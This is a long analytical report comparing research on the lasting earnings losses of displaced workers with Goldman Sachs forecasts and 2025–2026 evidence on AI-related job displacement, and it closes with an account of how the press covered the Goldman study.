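The highest of these estimates comes from Pennsylvania in the 1980s. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used state records to track workers' quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986, a method much later research has copied. Among workers who had been with the same firm since at least 1974, they compared 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. The records didn't show who had quit or been fired for poor work, so the economists looked separately at people who left firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30%, since most of them had probably lost their jobs for economic reasons.

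Six years after losing their jobs, these workers were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than Jacobson and colleagues would have expected otherwise. The gap was 25% of their earlier pay and had hardly narrowed after the third year.

Their pay had also begun to fall behind about three years before they left, probably in part because their firms were already laying them off temporarily. If the economists had used only pay in the year before the workers left as their baseline, they would have estimated a loss nearly 50% smaller. Mei and Rindels may have understated the harm in the same way, if they measured earnings growth from a worker's pay just before the job loss.

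A 25% loss is about three times the roughly 8% that the Goldman Sachs study implies in the earlier example with 20% growth. But the Pennsylvanians had all spent at least six years with one employer, while many people in the Goldman Sachs sample had probably held their jobs only briefly. Many of the Pennsylvanians also lost their jobs in a severe recession. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the losses would have been 30% smaller if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's, which would reduce the 25% loss to about 17.5%.

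The kind of layoff mattered even more. People who left firms that were not shrinking as much lost about half as much at first, and their pay recovered within three to five years. Some of them had probably quit for better jobs, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the 25% loss applies to long-serving workers at firms in deep trouble, not to everyone who loses a job. A long-serving employee laid off by a profitable software company in 2026 may lose less.

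*Employment, hours, and earnings consequences of job loss*, a study based on the government's surveys of displaced workers from 1984 to 2016, finds a much smaller loss of pay. People who moved from one full-time job to another took a fairly small cut on average, and a substantial minority earned more than before. Most of the cost of job loss came from the difficulty of finding full-time work. The small average cut fits Mei and Rindels' finding that pay drops only slightly when people start their new jobs. But the surveys compare new pay with old pay, so they miss the raises people would have received if they had kept their jobs.

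The lowest estimate comes from Sweden. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) found that people who had worked in declining occupations lost no more than 2–5% of their total earnings from 1986 to 2013, or between 7 and 17 months' pay over 28 years. The loss includes the effects of lower pay while in work, fewer years of work, and more time spent unemployed or retraining.

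People in shrinking occupations might have fallen behind even if their occupations had not shrunk, which makes the Goldman Sachs figures hard to interpret. Edin and colleagues address this problem by using data on workers' cognitive and other skills to compare similar people. In an earlier version of the paper, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2019) explained that they had also used employment forecasts to identify unexpected declines. This reduces the bias from people who leave early because they see a decline coming.

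The Swedish loss is small partly because it is averaged over everyone who started in the occupation, including those who never lost a job. If one in five workers lost 15% of their career earnings and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 3%. Mei and Rindels counted only people who had lost their jobs.

| Study | Whose earnings | Compared with | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, April 2026 | Americans displaced from technology-disrupted occupations | People never displaced | About 8% of yearly pay after ten years, in the example with 20% growth |
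| Jacobson and colleagues | Pennsylvanians with at least six years at a firm that then shrank sharply | Workers who stayed with their firms | 25% of earlier pay after six years |
| Edin and colleagues | Swedes in declining occupations, displaced or not | Similar workers in other occupations | 2–5% of total pay over 28 years |

The last column mixes yearly and total pay, which exaggerates the differences. In the Goldman Sachs example, the technology-displaced worker lost $33,000 over ten years, with a pay gap that grew in equal steps. The never-displaced worker earned about $666,000 in that time, so the loss was about 5% of total pay, at the top of the Swedish range.

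The comparison group can also change the result within a single study. When Jacobson and coauthors compared displaced workers only with those who had kept their jobs at the same firms, the estimated earnings loss after five years fell from $1,500 a quarter to $1,200. The firms' decline had also hurt the pay of the workers who stayed, so the smaller figure leaves out some of the harm.

### How much of the loss is due to technology

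Mei and Rindels blamed much of the damage on technology that made workers' skills less valuable. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) provides the best independent support, attributing 45% of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change in the worker's old occupation.

*Technological change and the consequences of job loss* uses job advertisements to measure how much employers' demands for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, and matches the results with the government's data on displaced workers. People lost the most if they came from occupations where these demands had grown fastest. Those who then changed occupation accounted for this pattern.

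Suppose an engineering firm lays off a draughtsman who draws by hand. His occupation may not have shrunk, since other firms still hire draughtsmen, but they want people who can use design software. He takes a lower-paid job in a warehouse office, where his eye for detail is of some use.

Braxton and Taska's 45% is close to Mei and Rindels' finding that about half of the ten-year gap was specific to technology-disrupted occupations. The studies agree on the mechanism, but the similar size may be a coincidence because the figures measure different things. Braxton and Taska explained a share of the average loss among all displaced workers, while Mei and Rindels measured the extra loss for people from the occupations that shrank most.

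If Braxton and Taska are right, AI could make layoffs more costly for workers even in occupations that keep growing. A programmer who has never used AI tools could lose her job for an unrelated reason and find that every vacancy now requires experience with them. The Goldman Sachs study would miss such a case.

But outdated skills can't explain the whole loss. Among the Pennsylvanians whom Jacobson and colleagues followed, factory workers who took jobs outside manufacturing ended up 38% below their expected earnings. Those who stayed in exactly the same industry were still 20% below. They were probably doing much the same work as before, so they must have lost something tied to their old employer, such as pay for long service or a place at a firm that paid unusually well.

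Retraining could restore only the part of the loss that is due to skills. It might help the draughtsman return to his occupation, but it would do little for a machinist whose skills are still in demand and who lost a job at the highest-paying employer in town. Braxton and Taska suggest that governments may want to encourage retraining during unemployment, but they inferred this from the cause of the losses and did not test a training programme.

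The time retraining takes may also matter a good deal. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, found that displaced workers who lost little had moved quickly to new industries, occupations and especially regions. Similar workers with catastrophic losses eventually made about as many moves, but more slowly. The delay itself may have harmed them, or they may have moved late because they had no good offers. If the delay did harm them, a two-year course could do more harm than a short one, unless it led to a much better job.

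### Who loses most

Hanushek and colleagues found that most displaced workers recovered quickly, and that a small number with catastrophic losses accounted for the average loss. An average can therefore be a poor guide to what happens to most workers. If eight workers out of ten lose 2% of their earnings and the other two lose 42%, the average loss is 10%, although nobody lost close to that amount. The same pattern could underlie the Goldman Sachs results, in which case the "decade of lower wages" in the headlines would describe a minority of technology-displaced workers, who would be much worse off than the headlines suggested.

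It is hard to predict who will be in that minority. Hanushek and colleagues found large differences even among people of the same age, sex and education who had lost jobs at the same firm. Low earnings are one clue. In the earlier Swedish paper, the lowest earners in each declining occupation lost considerably more than the average.

Age is a less reliable predictor of a worker's losses. Mei and Rindels found that younger technology-displaced workers lost less, but Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), the published version of the Pennsylvania study, found that losses depended only slightly on age. One difference is that even the young workers in the Pennsylvania study had been with the same firm for years. Young people may recover well mainly because they usually have not been in their jobs for long. If so, a 30-year-old who has spent ten years at one insurer could do as badly as an older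 colleague.

Losses also vary widely between countries, so the American results may not apply to Europe, where the Goldman Sachs study also made news. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) used the same method on records from seven European countries. Displaced workers lost least in Denmark and Sweden and three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because southern Europeans were less likely to find another job. Losses in France and Austria were in between. In all seven countries, much of the fall in wages came from losing an employer that paid well, as the Pennsylvania results would suggest.

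The United States was not one of the seven countries, so the study can't show where Americans would rank. But Sweden, the source of the 2–5% estimate, was among the countries where job loss cost workers the least, so people in declining occupations elsewhere could easily lose more.

The VATT Institute for Economic Research (2022), a Finnish institute that took part in the research, argued that labour market policies could reduce the differences between countries. This is plausible because many such policies are meant to help people find work, which southern Europeans had the most trouble doing. But Denmark and Spain differ in many other ways, including their usual rates of unemployment, and a comparison of seven countries can't separate the effect of policy from the effects of all these other differences.

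### Workers displaced from 2023 to 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), published on 27 August, has the newest official figures. It counted 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025, just before spring 2026. The previous survey counted 6.3 million for 2021 to 2023, and the one before that counted 8.6 million for 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic closed many businesses.

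The 7.4 million displaced workers include 3.3 million long-tenured workers, who had held the lost job for at least three years. About two-thirds of these long-tenured workers were working again in January 2026, about the same share as two years earlier. But among all displaced workers, the share who were unemployed rose from 16.4% to 19.3%.

Of the long-tenured workers who had moved from one full-time job to another, 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024). The survey covers about 60,000 of the country's roughly 130 million households, so the 49% is probably based on about 600 people, which is enough to make a fall of 13 percentage points unlikely to be chance.

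Lichtenberg mentioned this drop in his article on Goldman Sachs' October research and wrote that "the pay hit is already showing up in the broader data". The drop is weak evidence of an effect of AI, because 49% is low only compared with the two previous surveys. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share was 63% in January 2022 but 51% in January 2018, nearly five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

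Inflation may explain why the results of those two surveys looked so good. The Bureau asks people what they earned in their old job and what they earn now, and it mentions no adjustment for rising prices. If it makes none, the rapid rise in prices and wages after the pandemic would have made it easier to match an old salary in dollars. Some people who appeared to have recovered by January 2024 would then have been worse off in real terms.

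Pay changes also varied widely. More than a quarter of the re-employed full-time workers were earning at least 20% less than before, while more than a fifth were earning at least 20% more.

The differences between industries don't point clearly to AI either. The table below gives the share of re-employed full-time workers who took a pay cut, calculated from the Bureau's figures.

| Industry of the lost job | Share earning less than before |
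|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 56% |
| Financial activities | 52% |
| All industries | 51% |
| Professional and business services | 43% |
| Information | 40% |

The pay cuts were less common in information and in professional and business services than in factories. If AI were the main reason for the cuts, they should have been more common in those two sectors, where much of the work is writing, coding and analysis. But the information figure probably comes from only about 20 people, so it could be badly wrong, and the figure for professional and business services comes from only about 80.

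The re-employment figures are equally mixed. The share of long-tenured displaced workers from the information industry who were working again rose from 47% in January 2024 to 77% in January 2026. Among those from professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and computer consulting, the share who were unemployed rose from 20% to 31% over the same two years. In 2026, nearly 30% of those from office and administrative jobs were unemployed, compared with 18% of all long-tenured displaced workers. These groups are also small, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics concluded that re-employment rates differed little between the main groups of occupations.

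Employers had abolished the position or shift of 44% of the long-tenured workers, up from 37.5% in the previous survey. This increase does fit the reports of AI-related cuts, but it could also come from removing a layer of managers or moving a department to another city.

People who lost their jobs in March 2026 are not in these figures and should first appear in the survey for January 2028.

### Workers from AI-exposed jobs

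In a note that Goldman Sachs published on 29 October 2026, Mei used the same government survey to compare people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers. Lichtenberg reported that those from AI-exposed jobs took about a month longer to find work and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies.

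Mei's comparison identifies people by occupation, not by why they lost their jobs. A bookkeeper whose employer, a furniture chain, went bankrupt would count as displaced from an AI-exposed job even if the chain had never used AI. Lichtenberg's phrase "AI-displaced workers" suggests that AI caused the job losses, which the data can't show.

AI could still be the reason the bookkeeper's search took longer, if other firms were using it instead of hiring bookkeepers. But many AI-exposed jobs are office jobs, and employers may have been hiring few office workers because of high interest rates or because they had hired too many a few years before. Office workers may also generally take longer to find suitable jobs. A useful test would be to compare people displaced from the same occupations before 2022 with other workers displaced at that time. If they already took a month longer to find work,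 AI would not be needed to explain the delay. If they found work just as quickly, AI would be a much more likely explanation.

The result is probably based on a small number of people. The analysis covered more than 15,000 laid-off workers, according to *הפיטורים בגלל AI משאירים צלקת* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site Walla. The January 2026 survey would include only about 3,400 displaced workers, so most of the 15,000 must have come from earlier surveys. Perhaps a third of the 3,400 lost their jobs in 2025, and only some of those had AI-exposed jobs, which would leave a few hundred people at most.

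If Mei relied on the January 2026 survey for his newest cases, hardly anyone who lost a job in 2025 had been looking for a full year by then. The 10-point gap "a year after" would have to come from the few who lost their jobs in the first weeks of 2025, or from a statistical projection. The finding that the search took about a month longer is probably more reliable, though many people were still searching when surveyed, so the full length of their searches wasn't known.

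Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger group also went through fewer temporary jobs first and were less likely to take a second job alongside the new one. Mei called the younger workers' results "an encouraging sign", given concerns that AI would mostly harm recent graduates. Like the April study, however, his comparison left out graduates who had not been hired.

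Some of the age difference may not be due to AI, because older people generally find it harder to get work after a layoff. In the government survey, 73% of long-tenured workers aged 25 to 54 were working again in January 2026, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64. Age would explain part of the over-35s' five weeks if Mei compared them with displaced workers of all ages, but not if he compared them with people their own age.

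Goldman Sachs cautioned that it was "still too early" to judge how the effects differed by education and place. It is also too early to judge the effect on pay, because most of the ten-year gap in the April study opened after people had started new jobs. People displaced from AI-exposed jobs could therefore look just like earlier technology-displaced workers after one year and still end up much better or worse off after ten.

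## Forecasts and estimates: 6–7% of workers displaced, 16,000 jobs a month

When the April headlines appeared, Goldman Sachs expected AI to displace 6–7% of American workers, or about 11 million people, over roughly ten years. In June it raised the forecast to 9%, mainly because Briggs had changed how he measured job losses from earlier technologies. Both figures depend on an assumption about productivity, and little of the displacement seems to have happened by the end of 2026. Peng estimates AI's effect so far at 16,000 jobs a month. That is small for a country with 158 million people on payrolls, and the evidence is strongest for young workers.

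### How Goldman Sachs arrived at 6–7%

Briggs and Dong assume that AI will raise labour productivity, or output per hour of work, by 15% once companies have fully adopted it. They multiply this by the share of jobs that earlier technologies displaced for each 1% of extra productivity. Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, quoted the result from their January note, which was that 6–7% of workers would be displaced. This implies a share of about 0.40% to 0.47%.

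If a company's 100 employees became 15% more productive, 87 of them could produce as much as all 100 did before. The other 13 would be surplus only if sales didn't grow. At a ratio of 0.40 to 0.47, past technologies displaced about half that many, probably because lower costs brought in more customers and some staff moved to other work.

The 6–7% figure is older than this calculation. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), a podcast recorded that July, Briggs said that the bank's productivity forecasts had "always assumed" it. He had just reworked the numbers to check it and had come out "broadly in the ballpark". This is weaker support than a fresh estimate would have been, because an economist checking a familiar number may stop looking for errors once he gets close to it.

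Two weeks later, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gave a range of 3% to 14%, or 5 million to 23 million people, depending on the assumptions. Few of the later news stories mentioned this range. The bank also calculated that existing uses of AI would put only 2.5% of employment at risk if they spread across the whole economy and cut jobs in proportion to the time saved. Most of the 6–7% therefore depended on uses that companies had not yet found in mid-2025.

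### Eleven million displaced, one million unemployed

Fortune (2026) put the 6–7% at roughly 11 million jobs. Briggs and Dong expected unemployment to rise by about 0.6 percentage points, or 1 million people, at its peak. The two figures can both be right because the first counts everyone who loses a job to AI over ten years, while the second counts only those still looking for work at the peak.

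If AI displaced 11 million people at an even pace, about 92,000 would lose their jobs each month, or 5% of the 1.9 million people employers laid off in March 2026. If they took four months on average to find work, about 370,000 of them would be unemployed at any time. If they took a year, 1.1 million would be. A peak of 1 million therefore allows for slow searches, or for job losses that are concentrated in some years. It leaves out the effect of lower pay in the next job, which can last much longer than the search.

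The rise in unemployment depends heavily on how quickly companies adopt AI. Briggs and Dong found that in the past, each extra percentage point of productivity growth from technology raised unemployment by 0.3 points for about a year. A 15% gain spread over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which would raise unemployment by 0.45 points. If companies adopted AI within two years, the gain would be 7.5 points a year and unemployment would rise by about 2.25 points. Briggs' own estimate for adoption within one to three years was 2 to 2.5 points.

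The January note included worse scenarios, which the newsletter article *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse* summarized.

| Scenario | Peak rise in the unemployment rate | Additional unemployed people |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption over about ten years, with displacement as in the past | 0.6 points | 1 million |
| Faster adoption, or more displacement than in the past | 1.2 points | about 2 million |
| Both | 2.4 points | 4 million |

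The worst case would have taken unemployment from 4.3% in March 2026 to 6.7%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The two forecasts differ largely because they are based on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Briggs said in 2025 that his analysis left out artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all kinds of work), and that such AI would probably disrupt jobs more.

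### From 6–7% to 9%

In June 2026 Briggs said on Goldman Sachs' podcast that AI would lead about 9% of workers, or 15 million people, to leave their jobs and find new ones over ten years. He still assumed a 15% rise in productivity, so neither faster-than-expected improvement in AI nor an increase in layoffs explains why he raised the forecast.

According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, the measure of past job losses changed from the stock of unemployed workers to the flow of workers out of their jobs. Suppose a new machine displaces 100 workers in a town over a year, and 60 of them have found other work by December. Unemployment has risen by only 40, so measuring job losses by unemployment would miss the other 60, while counting everyone who left a job would include all 100.

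Under the new method, each 1% of technology-driven productivity raises the rate of job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over the next two years. At 0.6, a 15% productivity gain raises the rate by 9 points, or about 15 million workers. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* gave the ratio as about half a point and said the 15 million came from it, but a ratio of 0.5 gives 7.5 points, or about 12.5 million workers, 2.5 million fewer.

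The new method is better suited to counting displaced workers, though it may count too many. Economists usually measure job destruction as the fall in employment at workplaces that shrink or close, which includes jobs left unfilled after someone retires. If Briggs used that measure, some of the 15 million would be jobs lost without a layoff.

In October Briggs wrote that AI could displace "up to" 9% of workers and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%, Lichtenberg reported. Three percent is about 5 million jobs. Lichtenberg also noticed that Briggs, who in June had spoken of workers being "reallocated to new positions", called them displaced in October. Both descriptions refer to the same people, but readers are more likely to picture displaced workers as unemployed.

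The McKinsey Global Institute has projected that 6 million to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035. The midpoint, 11 million, matches Goldman Sachs' older figure, but the two don't confirm each other because they count different workers. Goldman Sachs' figure includes a claims clerk who loses her job and takes the same job at another insurer, while McKinsey's does not.

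### How far to trust the forecast

The displacement estimate is proportional to the assumed productivity gain of 15%. Briggs and Dong estimate that AI could automate 25% of all work hours. If it did all of that work with no human time, productivity would rise by a third. If it only made people faster at those tasks, by the 23% average that the bank found in academic studies, productivity would rise by about 5%. At a ratio of 0.6, the first case would displace 20% of workers and the second 3%. The assumed 15% productivity gain is a sensible guess between the two cases.

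The ten-year assumption is also uncertain. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, argued on the June podcast that adoption would take much longer than the growth of AI's abilities. A system that checks in patients at a doctor's office, for example, may need access to private records, and one reliable enough for the job may cost too much to run. Large businesses would therefore automate well before small ones.

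So far, companies have adopted AI somewhat faster than they predicted. In the spring, 22.7% of US workplaces expected to be using it within six months, and by December 25.0% were (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). As Thompson would expect, growth had slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten people. Both percentages cover any use of AI, even just drafting emails.

A recession could bring much of the displacement forward, because firms tend to cut routine jobs in downturns. Briggs showed in October that the share of Americans in such jobs fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. He also found that productivity gains from technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more than the usual 0.3 when the national rate was already rising.

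Goldman Sachs has used this pattern to explain why 2026 was quieter than it expected. In March, the bank forecast that unemployment would edge up to 4.5% during the year, and Briggs said AI would be the big story in the labour market. Unemployment in November was 4.0%. In their outlook for 2027, the bank's economists wrote that the feared wave of layoffs had not come and that AI displacement would have a larger impact after another year of few hires and few layoffs. They may well be right, since the history of routine jobs supports them, but nobody can disprove a forecast of layoffs in the next recession until one happens.

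The ratio of job losses to productivity is the hardest part to defend, because it is based on very few comparable technologies. Briggs named electricity and information technology as the best precedents, and said that with so few cases "we do have to be fairly humble". The ratio also hides large differences between occupations. Thompson gave the examples of taxi drivers and proofreaders. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job and pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the easiest part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders with better pay. If AI's effects are more like those of satellite navigation, it could raise productivity a lot and displace few people, but lower wages.

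Daron Acemoglu, also an economist at MIT, doubts the other half of the forecast, that new jobs will absorb displaced workers. Briggs points out that technology has created about 85% of the growth in jobs over the past 80 years, and he calculates that job creation would need to speed up by only 5%. With 30 million new jobs a year, 5% is 1.5 million more a year, or 15 million over a decade. Acemoglu replies that no law of economics makes job creation match job destruction, and that job creation has mostly fallen short for workers without a college degree since the late 1970s.

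Acemoglu expects a net loss of less than 2% to 4% of jobs over five years. This could be worse than Goldman Sachs' higher figure of 9%, because his figure counts only jobs that nothing replaces. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, said in Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) that he expected unemployment in ten years to be not very different from the current 4.1%. That is consistent with Briggs' figure of 15 million displaced workers only if nearly all of them find other work or leave the labour force.

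### Peng's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month

Peng gave each occupation two scores. One measures how easily AI could replace the people in it. The other, which economists at the International Monetary Fund developed, measures augmentation, or how much AI is likely to help them instead. Customer service representatives and interior designers can both use AI for much of their work, but designers visit sites and deal with less predictable tasks, so they score higher for augmentation.

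She then used a regression across many occupations to estimate how employment varied with the two scores. Lichtenberg reported on 6 April that, by her estimate, substitution had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month over the past year and augmentation had added about 9,000, a net loss of 16,000 a month.

A hypothetical example shows how such a number can come from data that don't record whether AI took anyone's job. Suppose 30 million people work in occupations that AI could easily take over, and employment there grows by 1% in a year, while in similar but safer occupations it grows by 2%. If AI explains the whole difference, it reduced employment by 300,000 jobs over the year, or 25,000 a month. If high interest rates or earlier overhiring explain half of the difference, AI's share is 12,500 jobs a month.

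This kind of comparison also misses anything that affects all occupations alike. If AI makes people richer and they spend more on restaurants and haircuts, employment may rise in every occupation and the regression won't show it. Goldman Sachs acknowledged that Peng's figures didn't fully capture this effect or hiring to build data centres, and that AI's true effect on employment was probably smaller than estimated.

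A rate of 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 a year, which fits the bank's estimate that AI had raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. AI can explain very little of the weakness in hiring. Employers made about 1.1 million fewer hires in April than they would have at the pre-pandemic rate, and even the full 25,000 would be about 2% of that shortfall.

The effect on young people was larger. In the occupations most open to substitution, the gap in unemployment between workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 had widened sharply from its pre-pandemic average. The pay gap between the two groups had also widened, by about 3.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of substitution risk. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average occupation and a fairly exposed one.

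A month before, Fortune had reported that the bank's economists saw no statistically significant link between AI adoption and the labour market as a whole. Peng may have found an effect because she separated occupations in which AI replaces people from those in which it helps them. When economists combine the two, gains in one group can hide losses in the other. In December, Dong and Briggs reported a statistically significant link even without that separation. They found that industries using more AI had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment.

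### The later figure of 11,000

At the end of May, Dong and Briggs estimated the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month. In *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, Lichtenberg (2026) presented this as an update of Peng's 16,000 and attributed the improvement almost entirely to data centre construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. Lichtenberg also described the 11,000 as a loss in "AI-affected industries", such as marketing, graphic design and customer service, none of which employs construction electricians. If the 11,000 excludes construction, adding construction jobs would reduce the net loss to about 2,000 a month. If it already includes construction, AI was eliminating about 20,000 jobs a month elsewhere. The first reading better fits Briggs' comments in June, when he spoke of a drag of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month from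 sectors like technology, management consulting and graphic design.

The construction figures are uncertain. Goldman Sachs's March article estimated that data centres had added 216,000 construction jobs since 2022. The bank's estimate was 212,000 at the end of May and 319,000 in December. These totals are estimates of how far construction employment has grown beyond its normal trend. At 9,000 jobs a month, the total should have risen by more than 20,000 between March and May, so the bank must have revised its earlier numbers or changed its method. Many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

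### 15,341 and 16,000

Employers attributed 15,341 of the job cuts they announced in March to AI. Four days after that figure came out, Fortune reported Peng's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month. The two numbers are close only by chance, so neither confirms the other.

The 15,341 is a count for one month, while Peng's figure is an average over about a year. In the twelve months to March 2026, employers attributed an average of 6,000 to 7,000 job cuts a month to AI, less than half of her estimate. The monthly count rose to 38,579 in May and had fallen to 1,265 by October. AI's effect on employment is very unlikely to have shrunk by 97% in those five months.

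The two figures also cover different events. Peng's includes jobs that employers never advertised, which no announcement would mention, and she subtracted the jobs that AI had helped to create. The count of announcements makes no such subtraction, and it includes cuts, some of them abroad, that companies made to pay for AI. Adding the two to get 31,000 lost jobs would also be wrong, because a clerk whose employer announced that AI would replace her could be counted in both.

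### Young workers in payroll records

Stanford University researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) have much more detailed data on the young workers whom Peng found to be worst affected. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they used monthly records from ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to that of people the same age in less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers was stable.

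The researchers controlled for changes at each firm, so software companies that were shrinking for other reasons should not have produced the result. The result also held when they excluded technology firms, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work. Pay had changed little. This is hard to reconcile with Peng's estimate of a widening pay gap, though she compared different age groups and used different data.

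In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their study to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They reported that AI had not displaced workers across the whole economy, but that the employment gap for young people in exposed occupations had reached 19%. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, put the gap at 15% in July 2025 on the same measure and said it came mostly from less hiring, not layoffs.

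The 19% gap measures how far young people's employment in highly exposed occupations fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at 89, a fall of 11%. Some of the missing workers would be in other jobs. The gap is also consistent with a small effect on total employment. If 2 million young people would otherwise have been working in highly exposed occupations, 19% of them is 380,000, or about 9,000 a month since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

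AI may not explain the whole gap. 冷眸 listed caveats from the new version: the gap shrinks when the economists allow for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys, and part of it opened before many companies were using generative AI. *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse* mentions a paper by other economists showing that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations also began to rise early, in early 2022, well before ChatGPT. The gap might have kept widening for the same reasons it first opened, but its further increase in the past year, as more companies adopted AI, makes it more likely that AI is part of the cause.

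Data from other countries offer some support. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs found that job openings had grown more slowly since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States. Employment in call centres was 39% below its trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). Call centres are probably the best case for an effect of AI, because chatbots can already do much of the work. But companies have been moving these jobs to cheaper countries for decades, which could have lowered employment in all three.

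*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large effect on young people. It uses the government's household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the labour market. Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including those who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

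Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work from home. Many of those occupations are also exposed to AI, so economists could easily confuse the effects of the two. The Stanford result held when the 2025 version excluded jobs that can be done from home, which suggests that remote work can't fully explain it.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons cover all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, so a loss of jobs in a few occupations would be hard to see in a survey of this size. They also measured unemployment, while the Stanford economists measured employment in particular occupations. A graduate who trained as a programmer, found no vacancy and took a job in a shop would widen the gap the Stanford economists found without counting as unemployed.

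## Press coverage in the United States and Europe

Reporters at a few American newsrooms wrote most of the original coverage of the Goldman Sachs study, and several other outlets rewrote their articles. The coverage mostly got the main results right. Some journalists, however, mistook a history of occupations like typing for a study of technology companies, or wrote as if Mei and Rindels had measured harm done by AI. The study got very little attention in Europe.

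### Who reported what

Business Insider, CNN, Fortune and Yahoo Finance all covered the study within about a day. So did the Wall Street Journal, which Wilkins credited in his Futurism article for the quotation from Mei and Rindels. Other outlets republished some of the articles in full. KTVZ, a television station in Oregon, ran Wallace's CNN story, and AOL carried Sor's from Business Insider. Readers who find the same article on several sites could mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

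Other outlets rewrote existing reports. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* and Tech Newsday's *AI layoffs are leading to longer job searches and lower pay* (2026) contain the same results, company examples and executives' remarks as Brian Sozzi's Yahoo Finance report. IBTimes UK credited Yahoo Finance for one of the interviews.

| Outlet and date | Headline claim | Results kept | Results left out | Set beside |
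|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider (Sor), 6 April | AI disruption will lead to a "yearslong pay cut" | Search time, first pay cut, both ten-year gaps, downgrading, retraining | Younger workers' smaller losses, marriage | Forecast of up to 7%; 16,000 jobs a month |
| CNN (Wallace), 6 April | Losing a job to AI "leaves lasting scars" | Search time, first pay cut, 10-point gap, marriage, recessions, younger workers, retraining | 5-point gap, downgrading | Forecast of 6–7%, or 11 million workers |
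| Fortune (Lichtenberg), 6 April | Gen Z "isn't the most at risk" | Nearly all | Little of importance | Forecast of 6–7% |
| Yahoo Finance (Sozzi), 6 or 7 April | Laid-off tech workers face a long search and lower pay | Search time, first pay cut, downgrading | All ten-year results, recessions, younger workers, retraining | Technology job cuts in March |
| Futurism (Wilkins), April | People who lose jobs to AI are in for "a World of Pain" | Ten-year gap with the never-displaced, homeownership, marriage, recessions | 5-point gap, younger workers, retraining | Neither |
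| IBTimes UK, April | Tech workers displaced by AI face pay cuts and longer job hunts | As Yahoo Finance | As Yahoo Finance | Technology job cuts in March |
| Tech Newsday, 8 April | AI layoffs "are leading to" longer searches and lower pay | As Yahoo Finance | As Yahoo Finance | Technology job cuts in March |

None of these outlets cited both the March job cuts and the 6–7% forecast, but someone who read several of them could combine their reports and conclude that the layoffs were the start of 11 million job losses, each followed by ten years of lower pay.

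Wallace's article alone could suggest something similar, because she cited the 11 million figure alongside the study without mentioning that the forecast covered about ten years. But the forecast and the study describe different groups of people. The forecast also counts people whom other employers would still hire in the same occupation, and their prospects may be closer to those of workers displaced from stable occupations.

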